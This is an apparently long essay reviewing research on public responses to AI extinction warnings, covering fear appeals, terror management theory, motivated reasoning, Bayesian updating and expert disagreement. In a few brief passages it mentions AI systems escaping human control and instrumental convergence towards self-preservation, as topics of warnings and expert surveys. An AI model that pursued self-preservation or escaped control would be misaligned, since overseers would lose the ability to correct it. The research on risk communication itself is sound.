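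Tannenbaum and colleagues tested two versions of the claim that efficacy matters. The strong version is that frightening messages backfire unless they include a statement about efficacy, and the weak version is that they work less well without one. The results supported the weak version. The average effect was 0.43 with an efficacy statement and 0.21 without one, and the researchers found no conditions under which fear appeals reliably backfired. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones, though the margin of error was wide.

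Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, later looked at the two kinds of efficacy separately. Across 158 comparisons covering 19,736 people, they counted only intentions and behaviour as outcomes and found an average effect of 0.31. The two meta-analyses share an author and many experiments, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

| What the frightening message told people | Average effect, in standard deviations |
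|---|---|
| The recommended action works | 0.35 |
| Nothing about whether it works | 0.18 |
| The action may not work | 0.23 |
| They are able to do it | 0.29 |
| Nothing about whether they are able to do it | 0.31 |
| The action is difficult | 0.09 |

Telling people that the action works was associated with about twice the effect, while telling them that they could take the action added nothing. Even messages that cast doubt on the action did not backfire on average.

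Most of these comparisons are between different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. Only 19 comparisons came from experiments that varied efficacy, and only one experiment varied the two kinds of efficacy separately. Individual results also differ a lot. In one smoking study in Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, a threatening message had no effect in the low-efficacy condition (−0.01) and a large effect in the high-efficacy condition (0.81). In a much smaller study of tetanus vaccination, the message worked about equally well with and without efficacy information.

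Some health psychologists think even the average effect is misleading. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, accepted only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people did. In the six that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, and then by 0.31 standard deviations. In *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018), the same three researchers and two colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support positive effects of fear appeals at all. The dispute is largely about which experiments to count. Both sides agree that a frightening message does little, at best, for people who don't believe they can act.

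Few studies have measured whether fear appeals change behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found only one that measured whether people got vaccinated, and the fear appeal in that study made no difference.

About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis concerned health. The closest parallel to AI is probably the environment, where one person's actions also have little effect on the outcome. Across 11 comparisons on environmental and social topics, the average effect was 0.06. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 0.24 for a similar set of topics, but they counted attitudes as well. Perhaps fear changes what people think about a shared problem more easily than what they plan to do about it, although both figures rest on few experiments.

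### Fear and hope in articles about AI

Johanna Roniger tested fear and hope in messages about AI for her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, with funding from Lightspeed Grants. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe if people misused them or lost control of them. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope. Roniger took several of her questions from the 2023 Rethink Priorities poll.

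| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived risk from AI | Highest after the fear article, then the mixed article, then the hope article |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Higher than in the control group after all three articles, with no significant differences between them |
| Support for a six-month pause on some AI development | Highest after the fear article |
| Intention to read more about AI risk or discuss it | Slightly higher than in the control group after the fear article and after the hope article |

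The fear article had its clearest effect on the most extreme answers. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of its readers rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. Its readers were also a third as likely as the control group to rate the risk as extremely low. But they found the fear article less credible than readers found the other articles, which seems to have weakened its effect.

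Support for regulation was slightly higher after the hope article than after the other two, though chance could explain the difference. Readers of the hope article were more likely to think regulation would be effective, and people who thought so supported it more. People who felt more fear also supported regulation more, whichever article they had read. Roniger concluded that showing people regulation could work seemed even more important for winning their support than frightening them.

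However, people who felt more hopeful were less likely to support a pause. This makes sense if they took the article to mean that experts already had the problem under control. A message can give people hope by telling them that someone else is fixing the problem, or that a law would fix it if enough people demanded one. Only the second kind gives them a reason to act. Roniger's hope article stressed existing efforts, so we can't tell from her experiment how well a call for action would have done.

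The main weakness of the experiment is that Roniger wrote only one article for each emotion. The articles also differed in their examples, arguments and credibility, and any of these could have caused the differences between groups. To separate the effect of fear from the effects of a particular article, she would have needed several articles for each emotion. She asked readers what they had felt, but the links between their feelings and their opinions are only correlations, like the link between vividness and concern in Ward's experiment.

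She also tested many outcomes without firm predictions, as she acknowledged, which makes it more likely that some of the differences are due to chance. She could also have missed small real differences, because with about 300 people in each group, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations would go undetected more than half the time. Demand effects could explain part of the gap between the control group and the groups that read the three articles. She measured everything straight after people had read the articles.

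Roniger's results fit the wider research in one respect. The fear article dealt only with the danger, yet it did not backfire on average. But her questions mentioned responses that the article left out. A reader who is asked about a pause learns from the question that governments could do something. Someone who read the same article at home might not think of any response.

### Do thoughts of death make people reject the message?

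CFG and its co-authors are more pessimistic. They argue that a warning such as "everyone dies" reminds people of their own death, and that most people will defend themselves by dismissing the warning. They suggest that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with it".

Their argument relies on terror management theory, which holds that people cling to their culture's values and their own self-esteem to cope with the knowledge that they will die. Its central prediction, called the mortality salience effect, is that reminding people of death makes them defend their worldview more strongly. In a typical experiment, some people write about their own death while others write about something like dental pain. Everyone then judges an essay that criticises their country. If the theory is right, those who wrote about death will judge it more harshly.

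Hundreds of published experiments seemed to confirm this, and a 2010 meta-analysis found a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. The Many Labs 4 project later repeated a 1994 experiment with over 2,000 people in 21 laboratories, some of which had help from the original researchers. The average effect was 0.07, and the margin of error included zero. FORRT's *Role of consciousness and accessibility of death-related thoughts in mortality salience effects* records this as a failed replication.

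Supporters of the theory objected that some laboratories had tested fewer people than planned. *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, describes a reanalysis that varied which laboratories and participants to include. Most versions still gave evidence against the effect. A psychologist who had argued with the theory's supporters for over three decades still believed the effect was real, and reported that his own laboratory had found it more than a dozen times. His results deserve some weight, but many small successes in one laboratory are less convincing than a large test whose organisers committed to publishing whatever they found.

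Later evidence is mixed. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more failed replications, with 101 people in Norway and 784 in the United States. *Registered Replication Report* (2025) reports a successful replication, with 3,447 people in 22 laboratories, in which writing about death brought death-related thoughts to mind. This supports only an earlier step in the theory and doesn't establish that people then defended themselves against those thoughts.

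Reviews of the whole terror management literature have also lowered expectations. Benjamin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Using P-Curve to Find Evidential Value in the Terror Management Literature*, concluded that there was some real effect, but much smaller than psychologists had believed. The same group later reviewed over 600 studies. In Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a critic suggested that this later review might be "the nail in the coffin".

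Even a reliable mortality salience effect would not prove CFG's claim, because judging an unpatriotic essay more harshly is different from dismissing a warning about AI. Terror management theorists also propose a more relevant reaction, in which people immediately argue against a threatening message so that they can stop thinking about death. Tannenbaum and colleagues' data provide a rough test of this. Messages that used the word "death" had an average effect of 0.16 on the day people saw them, compared with 0.34 for messages that did not. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. The researchers treated the two figures as equal because their margins of error overlapped, but margins can overlap even when a difference is probably real.

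Mentioning death may weaken a message at first. The evidence is limited, because messages that mention death probably also differ from others in topic and tone, and a researcher who makes many comparisons will find some differences by chance. The messages that mentioned death still persuaded people on average, as did most of the AI extinction messages that researchers have tested, including Roniger's fear article. If most people automatically rejected such warnings, their estimates of the risk should have stayed the same or fallen.

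### Fatalism and avoidance

Fatalism and information avoidance could explain the behaviour that CFG describes more simply, because neither requires a special defence against death. Fatalism is the belief that nothing one does will change the outcome. Information avoidance is choosing not to learn something, often because knowing it would be upsetting or useless. People may put off opening a credit card bill for the same reasons.

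If Imran thinks a few companies will decide what happens whatever he does, reading another essay about extinction will upset him and do him no good. He can believe the warning and still sensibly decide to watch football instead. Witte's model similarly predicts that people who feel helpless will try to control their fear.

Psychologists noticed avoidance long before terror management theory existed. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises 1953 work by Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach, who described three reactions to messages that make people anxious. Some people stopped paying attention, some became hostile to the person giving the warning, and some forgot the message, lost interest or played down the threat.

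Information avoidance could also explain why extinction warnings do better in paid experiments than in public, where people can scroll past a headline that upsets them. CFG cites very low numbers of internet searches for "AI extinction". Avoidance would produce that pattern, but so would boredom, disbelief or never having heard of the idea.

A researcher could separate these explanations by letting people choose what to read. Suppose 2,000 people read the opening of an article about AI, and can then continue or switch to one about gardening. For half of them the opening describes human extinction, and for the other half an equally severe but non-fatal loss of control over society. Some people in each half, chosen at random, also read about a law that could plausibly prevent the outcome.

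If people stop reading because they are reminded of death, more should stop reading the extinction article than the other one, and hearing about the law should make little difference. If they stop because they believe nothing can be done, hearing about the law should keep more of them reading both articles. If they avoid anything upsetting, many should stop reading both articles whether or not they hear about the law. If they find AI boring, those who stop should report no more fear than those who keep reading.

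Until someone runs a test like this, fatalism is a better working explanation than terror management. It needs fewer assumptions, and it fits the finding that frightening messages work better when they tell people that a response is effective. But no study has shown how many people ignore warnings about AI because they feel helpless. Some may ignore the warnings because they don't believe them, even though they feel able to act.

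## Group identity and motivated reasoning

People may also reject a warning because they don't want it to be true. Someone who earns a living from AI, or whose friends all laugh at talk of extinction, has a motive to doubt the danger whether or not it is real. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to favor a conclusion one wants for reasons other than its truth. Many researchers use it to explain why Americans disagree about climate change. But it is hard to distinguish from honest disagreement about whom to trust, and it probably explains less about people's views on AI than about their views on climate change.

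### How people reach the conclusions they want

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Kunda argued that people with a directional goal still try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed. The bias enters while they search their memories for evidence. A student who wants to believe she will do well may remember her good exam results more easily than her bad ones, and then feel that the evidence convinced her.

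*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker.

The most famous experiment on the subject is by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. They recruited 48 students, half strong supporters of the death penalty and half strong opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and one finding that it didn't. The students saw each study's result first, then its methods and criticisms of them. At each stage, they reported how their support for the death penalty had changed, on a scale from −8 to 8. Both groups thought the study that agreed with them was better conducted.

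| What students had read | Supporters' average change | Opponents' average change |
|---|---|---|
| Result: it deters | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Result: it doesn't deter | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Methods and criticisms of the study finding that it deters | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Methods and criticisms of the study finding that it doesn't | +0.7 | −0.8 |

Student supporters and opponents both moved towards a study's result when they had seen only the result. After they read the study's details, supporters reported becoming more supportive and opponents more opposed, whichever study they had read. Lord and colleagues concluded that giving both sides the same mixed evidence can drive them further apart.

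The experiment has two serious weaknesses. The students estimated how much their own minds had changed, which people do badly, as Wilson's pilot study of AI messages suggested. And everyone read both studies, so there was no comparison group to show the effect of the evidence. In 2014 the political scientist Alexander Coppock and a colleague repeated the procedure with 118 people online and found the same pattern in what people reported. But when they randomly varied which evidence people saw, both supporters and opponents moved towards the evidence.

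Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that mixed evidence seldom makes moderate people more extreme. They pointed out that some apparent polarisation comes from people forming an opinion for the first time rather than from existing opinions becoming more extreme.

### Science literacy and division over climate change

Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, thinks group loyalty motivates many disputes about risk. His explanation, identity-protective cognition, is that people fit their beliefs about a danger to those of the people they depend on. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City whose colleagues might shun him if he worried aloud about climate change. An English professor in Boston might lose friends by calling climate science a hoax. Neither person's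 opinion noticeably affects the climate, so being wrong does them almost no harm, but disagreeing with their friends or colleagues could do them a lot.

Kahan and colleagues surveyed 1,540 American adults. They asked how serious a risk climate change was, from 0 to 10, tested science knowledge and numeracy, and asked about values. "Hierarchical individualists" accept clear social ranks and dislike collective interference in people's decisions, and "egalitarian communitarians" hold roughly the opposite values. The researchers expected hierarchical individualists to doubt environmental dangers, because acknowledging those dangers would justify restrictions on industry.

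Hierarchical individualists rated the risk at 3.15 on average, and egalitarian communitarians rated it at 7.4. The disagreement was larger among people who knew more, but it should have been smaller if it came from ignorance. Higher scores for science literacy and numeracy went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The two groups' opinions about nuclear power followed the same pattern.

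This is good evidence against the simple information-deficit model. But test scores explained less than 2% of the differences in concern within either group, and knowledge only slightly widened a gap that was already very wide. The survey also can't show that people used their knowledge to defend their group. People who follow politics closely may know more science and also know better what their own side thinks. Kahan and colleagues called their interpretation provisional and said it needed experiments.

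### The gun control puzzle

In an experiment reported in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan and three colleagues asked people to interpret a table of invented results about cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* uses the same numbers to explain why the task is difficult.

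| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share with an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The percentages in the table, which participants had to calculate themselves, suggest that gun control reduces crime. Many people instead notice that 223 is larger than 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime. Some participants saw the table with the column headings swapped, which reversed the correct answer. Others saw the same numbers in a table about whether a skin cream cured rashes.

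In Kahan's study, more numerate people did much better on the skin cream problem. On the gun control problem, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited people's politics. Among roughly the most numerate tenth, 75% solved the skin cream problem and 57% solved the gun control one. Kahan's explanation is that numerate people stop thinking when they like the quick, wrong answer, but otherwise keep working until they find the mistake. The effect became known as motivated numeracy, and it suggests that better education may not settle political arguments.

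Kahan and colleagues' finding that more numerate people engage in more politically motivated reasoning has not held up well. One independent team reproduced it in Australia, but six other papers failed to and three had mixed results, according to Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. Kahan and a co-author suggested that the failures came from small, unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore tested 2,355 people on gun control and four other divisive topics, using a nationally representative panel that one of the original researchers had agreed beforehand was good enough. More numerate participants did not show more motivated reasoning.

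More numerate people gave more correct answers, and numeracy helped just as much when the correct answer was unwelcome. On gun control alone, numeracy helped more when the correct answer was unwelcome, the opposite of Kahan's result, though this could be due to chance. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024) also found that numeracy did not strengthen people's tendency to favour their own side.

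People were still 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their party. So partisans do seem to misread data in their party's favor, but skill with numbers doesn't make this bias worse.

### Disliking the remedy

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, proposed that people are also less willing to believe in a problem when they dislike the remedy. In one of their experiments, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, and then read about a policy response. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that 22% of Republicans thought temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy was a carbon tax or another regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market. The choice of policy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

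Liberals behaved similarly when the subject was crime. When the proposed solution to violent break-ins was looser gun laws, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happened.

These experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each. Dividing them by party and policy must have left few Republicans in each group, so the true difference may be much smaller than 33 points. Larger tests of climate messages have generally found small effects. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of the strategies changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points.

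Solution aversion could easily apply to AI, because campaigners often present the danger and the demand for a pause together. Suppose Greg runs a small software firm and distrusts regulators. His sister tells him that AI could wipe out humanity, so governments must halt its development. He may find reasons to doubt the danger because he hates the idea of a halt. A researcher could test this by giving everyone the same warning, then randomly assigning each person to read about either a worldwide ban or prizes for companies that make their systems easier to control. If people like Greg gave lower estimates of the danger after reading about the ban than after reading about the prizes, that would be evidence of solution aversion.

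It still wouldn't be proof. Greg might trust the warning less because he thinks people who want bans tend to exaggerate dangers. That would be a judgement about the source, and it might be correct.

### How honest people can end up further apart

Two people who want only the truth can read the same report and disagree more afterwards. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how. In its odds form, it is:

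odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the new evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a research institute warns that advanced AI is likely to escape human control. Rosa and Tom agree that the institute would probably issue this warning if it were true. Rosa thinks the institute is careful and rarely raises false alarms, but Tom thinks it would probably issue the warning whatever the evidence.

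| | Rosa | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim before reading | 25% (odds of 1 to 3) | 20% (odds of 1 to 4) |
| Chance of this report if the claim is true | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of this report if the claim is false | 15% | 75% |
| Likelihood ratio | 6 | 1.2 |
| Odds after reading | 2 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |
| Belief after reading | 67% | 23% |

The two began 5 percentage points apart and ended 44 points apart, although both became more convinced that the claim was true. Neither made an arithmetic mistake or preferred one answer to the other.

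The report may also change how much Tom trusts the institute. Suppose his 75% comes from giving a 20% chance that the institute is as careful as Rosa believes, and an 80% chance that it is alarmist and would issue such a report 90% of the time, whether or not the claim is true. Since he thinks the claim is probably false, he takes an alarming report as a sign of alarmism, and the same rule lowers his trust from 20% to about 8%. A second alarming report, based on new evidence, would then raise Rosa's belief in the claim to 92% and Tom's to just under 24%. Tom is following the rule exactly, though an observer might call him closed-minded.

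A report would move someone away from its conclusion if they thought such a report was more likely to appear when the conclusion was false than when it was true (a likelihood ratio below 1). For example, a farmer who thinks officials offer reassurance mainly when they have something to hide can reasonably become more worried when they reassure him.

### Telling motives from beliefs

Tom might instead have settled on 75% because he disliked the report's conclusion and wanted an excuse to ignore it. That would be motivated reasoning, but his survey answers would be the same. Kahan accepts that motivated reasoning needs a comparison of this kind. In *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, from the Cultural Cognition Project, he defines politically motivated reasoning in relation to a simple Bayesian model.

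The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised this difficulty in a 2019 review of research on climate opinion. People who reject a climate study may be protecting a conclusion they like, or they may want the truth and sincerely think the study isn't credible. Researchers can't tell which from most experiments. The psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand made a related objection. Republicans and Democrats differ both in what they want to be true and in what they already believe, so either could explain why they judge a study differently. The original gun control result could have arisen because numerate people relied more on their earlier beliefs, without any wish to defend their party.

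Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the effect of prior beliefs from that of political motivation by asking participants what they had believed about the topic beforehand. Accounting for those beliefs reduced the advantage of a politically welcome answer only slightly, from 9.3 percentage points to 8.1. Distrust of the source is also an unlikely explanation, because participants only had to say what the numbers in the table showed, which they could do correctly even if they didn't believe them.

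Some motivated reasoning in politics is probably real. Druckman himself has not abandoned the idea. In *Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather*, Bayes, Druckman and Molden review research that they say shows that motivated reasoning produces and sustains the divide over climate change.

If Tom distrusts the institute, he may listen to the same warning from someone he trusts, but if he dislikes the conclusion, he may stop trusting that person too.

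### Backfire is rare

Motivated reasoning seems rarely to go as far as the backfire effect, in which correcting a false belief makes people hold it more strongly. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading that it hadn't. Many people concluded that arguing with opponents was counterproductive. But when the political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, they found that backfire was very hard to produce and that most people moved towards the facts, even when these were embarrassing for their own side.

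Coppock has argued from many experiments that opposing groups usually change their views in the same direction, and by similar amounts, when they receive the same information. They still disagree afterwards because they started far apart. Voelkel and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the effects of their climate messages varied little between political parties.

There is some similar evidence about AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, found that political statements about AI and jobs had more influence on people whose earlier views they contradicted, which reduced disagreement. A minority may still react badly to extinction warnings, but there is little evidence to support campaigners avoiding conservatives for fear of making them less worried.

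### Party differences over AI

Party identity seems to affect beliefs about AI less than beliefs about the climate, since neither party's supporters mostly dismissed the danger of AI in 2026. Majorities of both Harris and Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that in the AP-NORC poll, most Democrats and most Republicans thought it important for the government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. Few people thought either party was better at handling AI.

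Kahan's account would predict that group identity has only weak effects on concern about AI. The refinery worker risks his friendships by worrying about the climate, but a Republican who worries about AI shares that worry with many other Republicans. People in either party might be embarrassed to sound like a science fiction film.

Liberals and conservatives have begun to diverge in how much they worry about AI. In YouGov's polls, concern about AI ending humanity rose sharply among liberals between 2023 and September 2026 but hardly changed among conservatives. If conservatives had started rejecting the danger to protect their identity, one would expect their concern to have fallen. They may instead have resisted news that would otherwise have worried them, or trusted the people giving the warnings less.

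Identity could also have made liberals more worried. Fortune notes that President Trump opposed slowing AI development and that 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. Some liberals may have become more suspicious of AI because a president they dislike defended its rapid development. That would also be motivated reasoning, even though it leads to the conclusion campaigners want.

Conservatism itself doesn't seem to make people calm about AI. In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, Castelo and Ward (2021) found that socially conservative Americans were somewhat less comfortable than liberals with relying on AI. In their first study, with 400 people recruited online, the correlation was about −0.12 for medical diagnosis and −0.20 for driverless cars. They thought conservatives were more sensitive to risk in general. Five years later, Republicans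 were less likely than Democrats to say that AI was developing too fast. The questions are different, since someone can distrust a driverless car and still want rapid progress. But a fixed personality trait can't easily explain why conservatives were more cautious on one measure and less cautious on the other. What politicians say and who holds power are more likely reasons.

The division between parties over AI could grow. In Fortune's account, data centres had become prominent in major races before the November 2026 midterm elections. If opinions about AI extinction become a sign of which party someone supports, Kahan's account predicts that the people who know most about the subject will be the most divided. Researchers could look for this now by checking whether the gap between parties is wider among people who follow AI closely. They could also tell a randomly chosen group what Trump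 has said about slowing AI, then ask everyone how dangerous AI is. If Republicans who heard his view gave lower estimates than other Republicans, party loyalty would be a plausible reason, although some might think he knows something they don't.

### Money, pleasure and rivalry with China

Other motives may matter more than party for some people. An engineer whose savings are mostly shares in an AI company has a strong reason to hope that AI is safe. Kunda's account suggests that he can believe this only if he can find a respectable argument for it. Such arguments are easy to find because experts disagree about AI catastrophe and nothing like it has ever happened. AI therefore leaves more room for motivated reasoning than a danger that is easy to measure.

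It's harder to show that money has this effect. The computer science students in Palm and colleagues' review may have been positive about AI partly because of their expected salaries, but they may also have liked it before they enrolled, or been reassured by what they knew about it. A better test would follow people as they took or left jobs at AI companies and compare them with similar people whose jobs didn't change.

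Enjoyment could work in a similar way. Priya, the teacher who plans lessons with a chatbot, might doubt the danger because accepting it would make her feel guilty about using the chatbot or afraid of losing it. Under the affect heuristic, by contrast, her liking for the chatbot would directly make AI seem safe. Telling her that a proposed law would not affect existing chatbots should make her more willing to accept the danger if guilt or fear were the reason for her doubt, but should make little difference if the reason were her general liking for AI.

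Rivalry with China may affect people's views on AI policy more than their beliefs about AI's danger. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call competing with China highly important. Some people who fear China might doubt the danger because admitting it would seem to require slowing down. Others might fully accept the danger but think that a slowdown in the United States alone would let a less careful government build the most powerful AI first. Both groups would say no to a pause, so to tell them apart, a pollster would have to ask how likely they think a catastrophe is and whether they would support a pause if China verifiably paused too.

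## Experts, executives and real incidents as reasons to believe a warning

Tom dismissed the research institute's warning because he thought the institute would have issued it whatever the evidence. He couldn't have checked the warning himself. To judge whether a future AI system will pursue aims its makers didn't intend, he would need to know how companies train these systems, and even people who know that disagree. Most people are in Tom's position, so they consider who is giving the warning and what that person might gain from it, or they wait to see whether anything goes wrong.

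Relying on experts is usually sensible. If four doctors separately advise Denise to have an operation, she doesn't need to study medicine before agreeing. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* describes research in which people with little motivation to examine a message relied on expert consensus. With a figure such as "97% of climate scientists", they don't have to learn the science.

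### The gateway belief model

According to the gateway belief model, people who learn that experts agree about a problem become more likely to believe in it and worry about it, which in turn makes them more likely to support action. Surveys had found that people who thought climate scientists agreed were more likely to support climate policies, but people who support those policies may simply assume that scientists are on their side. To get experimental evidence, Sander van der Linden and three colleagues tested the model in their 2015 paper, *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*.

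Climate change suits the model because scientists agree and the public underestimates how much. In at least 97% of the scientific literature, scientists accept that people are changing the climate, yet in recent surveys of six European countries, the public's estimates of the agreement ranged from 65% to 71% by country. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tried to correct this mistake in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, randomly dividing 10,527 people into three groups. The first read a control message, the second read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, and the third read both this and that 88% agree it is a crisis.

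| Outcome | Effect of the 97% message, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 |
| Beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | No direct effect |

The message clearly taught people what scientists think. The effect was 0.47 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the control group to about its 68th percentile. But worry rose only about a tenth as much, a change small enough to be due to chance. Adding that scientists see a crisis made no difference.

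The message may have had only a weak effect on worry because people can learn what scientists think without agreeing with them. Greg, who distrusts regulators, could accept the 97% figure and decide that scientists follow the crowd. Distrust is a less likely explanation, because the message corrected the estimates of people who distrusted climate scientists and people on the political right more than those of others, apparently because they had underestimated the agreement more to begin with.

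Experiments that told people doctors agree about vaccines have produced mixed results. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* (2015), people who read about this agreement supported vaccines more than a control group did, by 0.44 standard deviations. The control group had only 43 people, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. In *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* (2024), similar messages raised perceived agreement by about 10 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that this increased support for vaccination.

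The model also applies when perceived expert agreement falls. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes an experiment in which some people read that 97% of climate scientists agreed and others that only 63% did. Their beliefs about climate change followed the level of agreement they perceived. The experiments in *The gateway (mis)belief model* found that misinformation lowered perceived agreement, and climate beliefs with it. A message about experts could therefore reduce concern about AI if it makes people think experts are more divided than they had assumed.

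### AI experts disagree

AI campaigners have no equivalent of the 97% figure. The AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, while his fellow researcher Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Several questions were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

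| Statement | Share of all experts who agreed | Safety researchers' average, from 1 to 5 | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
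| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

Field found that the answers clustered into two outlooks. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others expected future AI to be more like an agent with drives of its own.

Of these experts, 77% think AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, and 43% think people exaggerate the danger. A campaigner could honestly cite the first figure and a sceptic the second. Since the two shares add up to 120%, at least 20% of the experts must have agreed with both statements. That group apparently thinks the danger deserves attention but less alarm than it gets.

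The survey is weak evidence about experts in general. About 90% of the people Field emailed didn't reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI risk. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from a fellowship programme that Field also belonged to. Opinions about how far away AGI is may also have changed since the survey. But even a rough survey is enough to show that AI experts are nowhere near 97% agreement on the danger.

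Field also found that the least concerned experts knew least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Field concluded that communication should begin by teaching AI safety concepts, which is the information-deficit model applied to experts. But researchers who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, so their worry could also have led to their knowledge.

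Warnings can worry people even when experts disagree. If a third of engineers thought a bridge might collapse, most drivers would take another route. How people react to disagreement about AI probably depends on what they had assumed. Someone who thought only cranks worry about AI might become more concerned on learning of the 77%, while someone who thought all experts were terrified might relax on learning of the 43%. Campaigners would need to know which assumption is more common to predict the effect of an honest summary.

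### When an expert's number lowers an estimate

Expert opinion was the least successful argument in the poll by AI Impacts, although Grace noted that people constantly use it in public. The argument's text mentioned experts who gave human extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%". A commenter suggested that this figure had lowered the answers of people who had started with higher estimates.

The suggestion is plausible because most people started higher than the experts' 5%. Suppose five readers begin with estimates of 1%, 5%, 11%, 30% and 73%, which have the same average (24%) and median (11%) as the poll answers. Each trusts the experts as much as their own judgement, so each moves halfway to 5%.

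| Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 11% | 8% |
| 30% | 17.5% |
| 73% | 39% |
| Average: 24% | Average: 14.5% |

All five readers believed the experts, and the average still fell by almost ten points. Distrust of experts could also explain the poor result, and so could chance, because so few people read each text. A researcher could test whether the figure matters by giving some people a text with the 5% figure, others the same text with 30%, and others a version with no number. If it does, estimates should rise among those who read the 30% version.

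A lower estimate isn't necessarily a failure for campaigners. The commenter doubted that the typical person expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction, because the world would look very different if they did. Someone who says 30% to express vague gloom might worry more after learning that specialists had thought about the question and settled on 5%. AI Impacts asked about probability, not worry, so its poll can't be used to check this.

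### Warnings from people who build AI

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for slower development so that regulation could catch up. Listeners can interpret such a warning in two very different ways.

Some people find an executive's warning about AI convincing because it goes against his own interests. People rarely admit to something damaging unless it's true, and an executive who calls his own product dangerous may frighten customers and investors and bring regulation on his company. One survey respondent in Toscano and Stone's *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) took the warnings this way, writing that AI was a mistake and that its creators "have said so themselves".

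Others see the warning as marketing. Saying that a product could overpower humanity implies that it is extremely powerful, which may attract investors. The warning may also encourage new rules, which may hurt small rivals more than a large company that can afford lawyers. An executive who warns of extinction but keeps building the technology also gives people an obvious reason to doubt that he means it.

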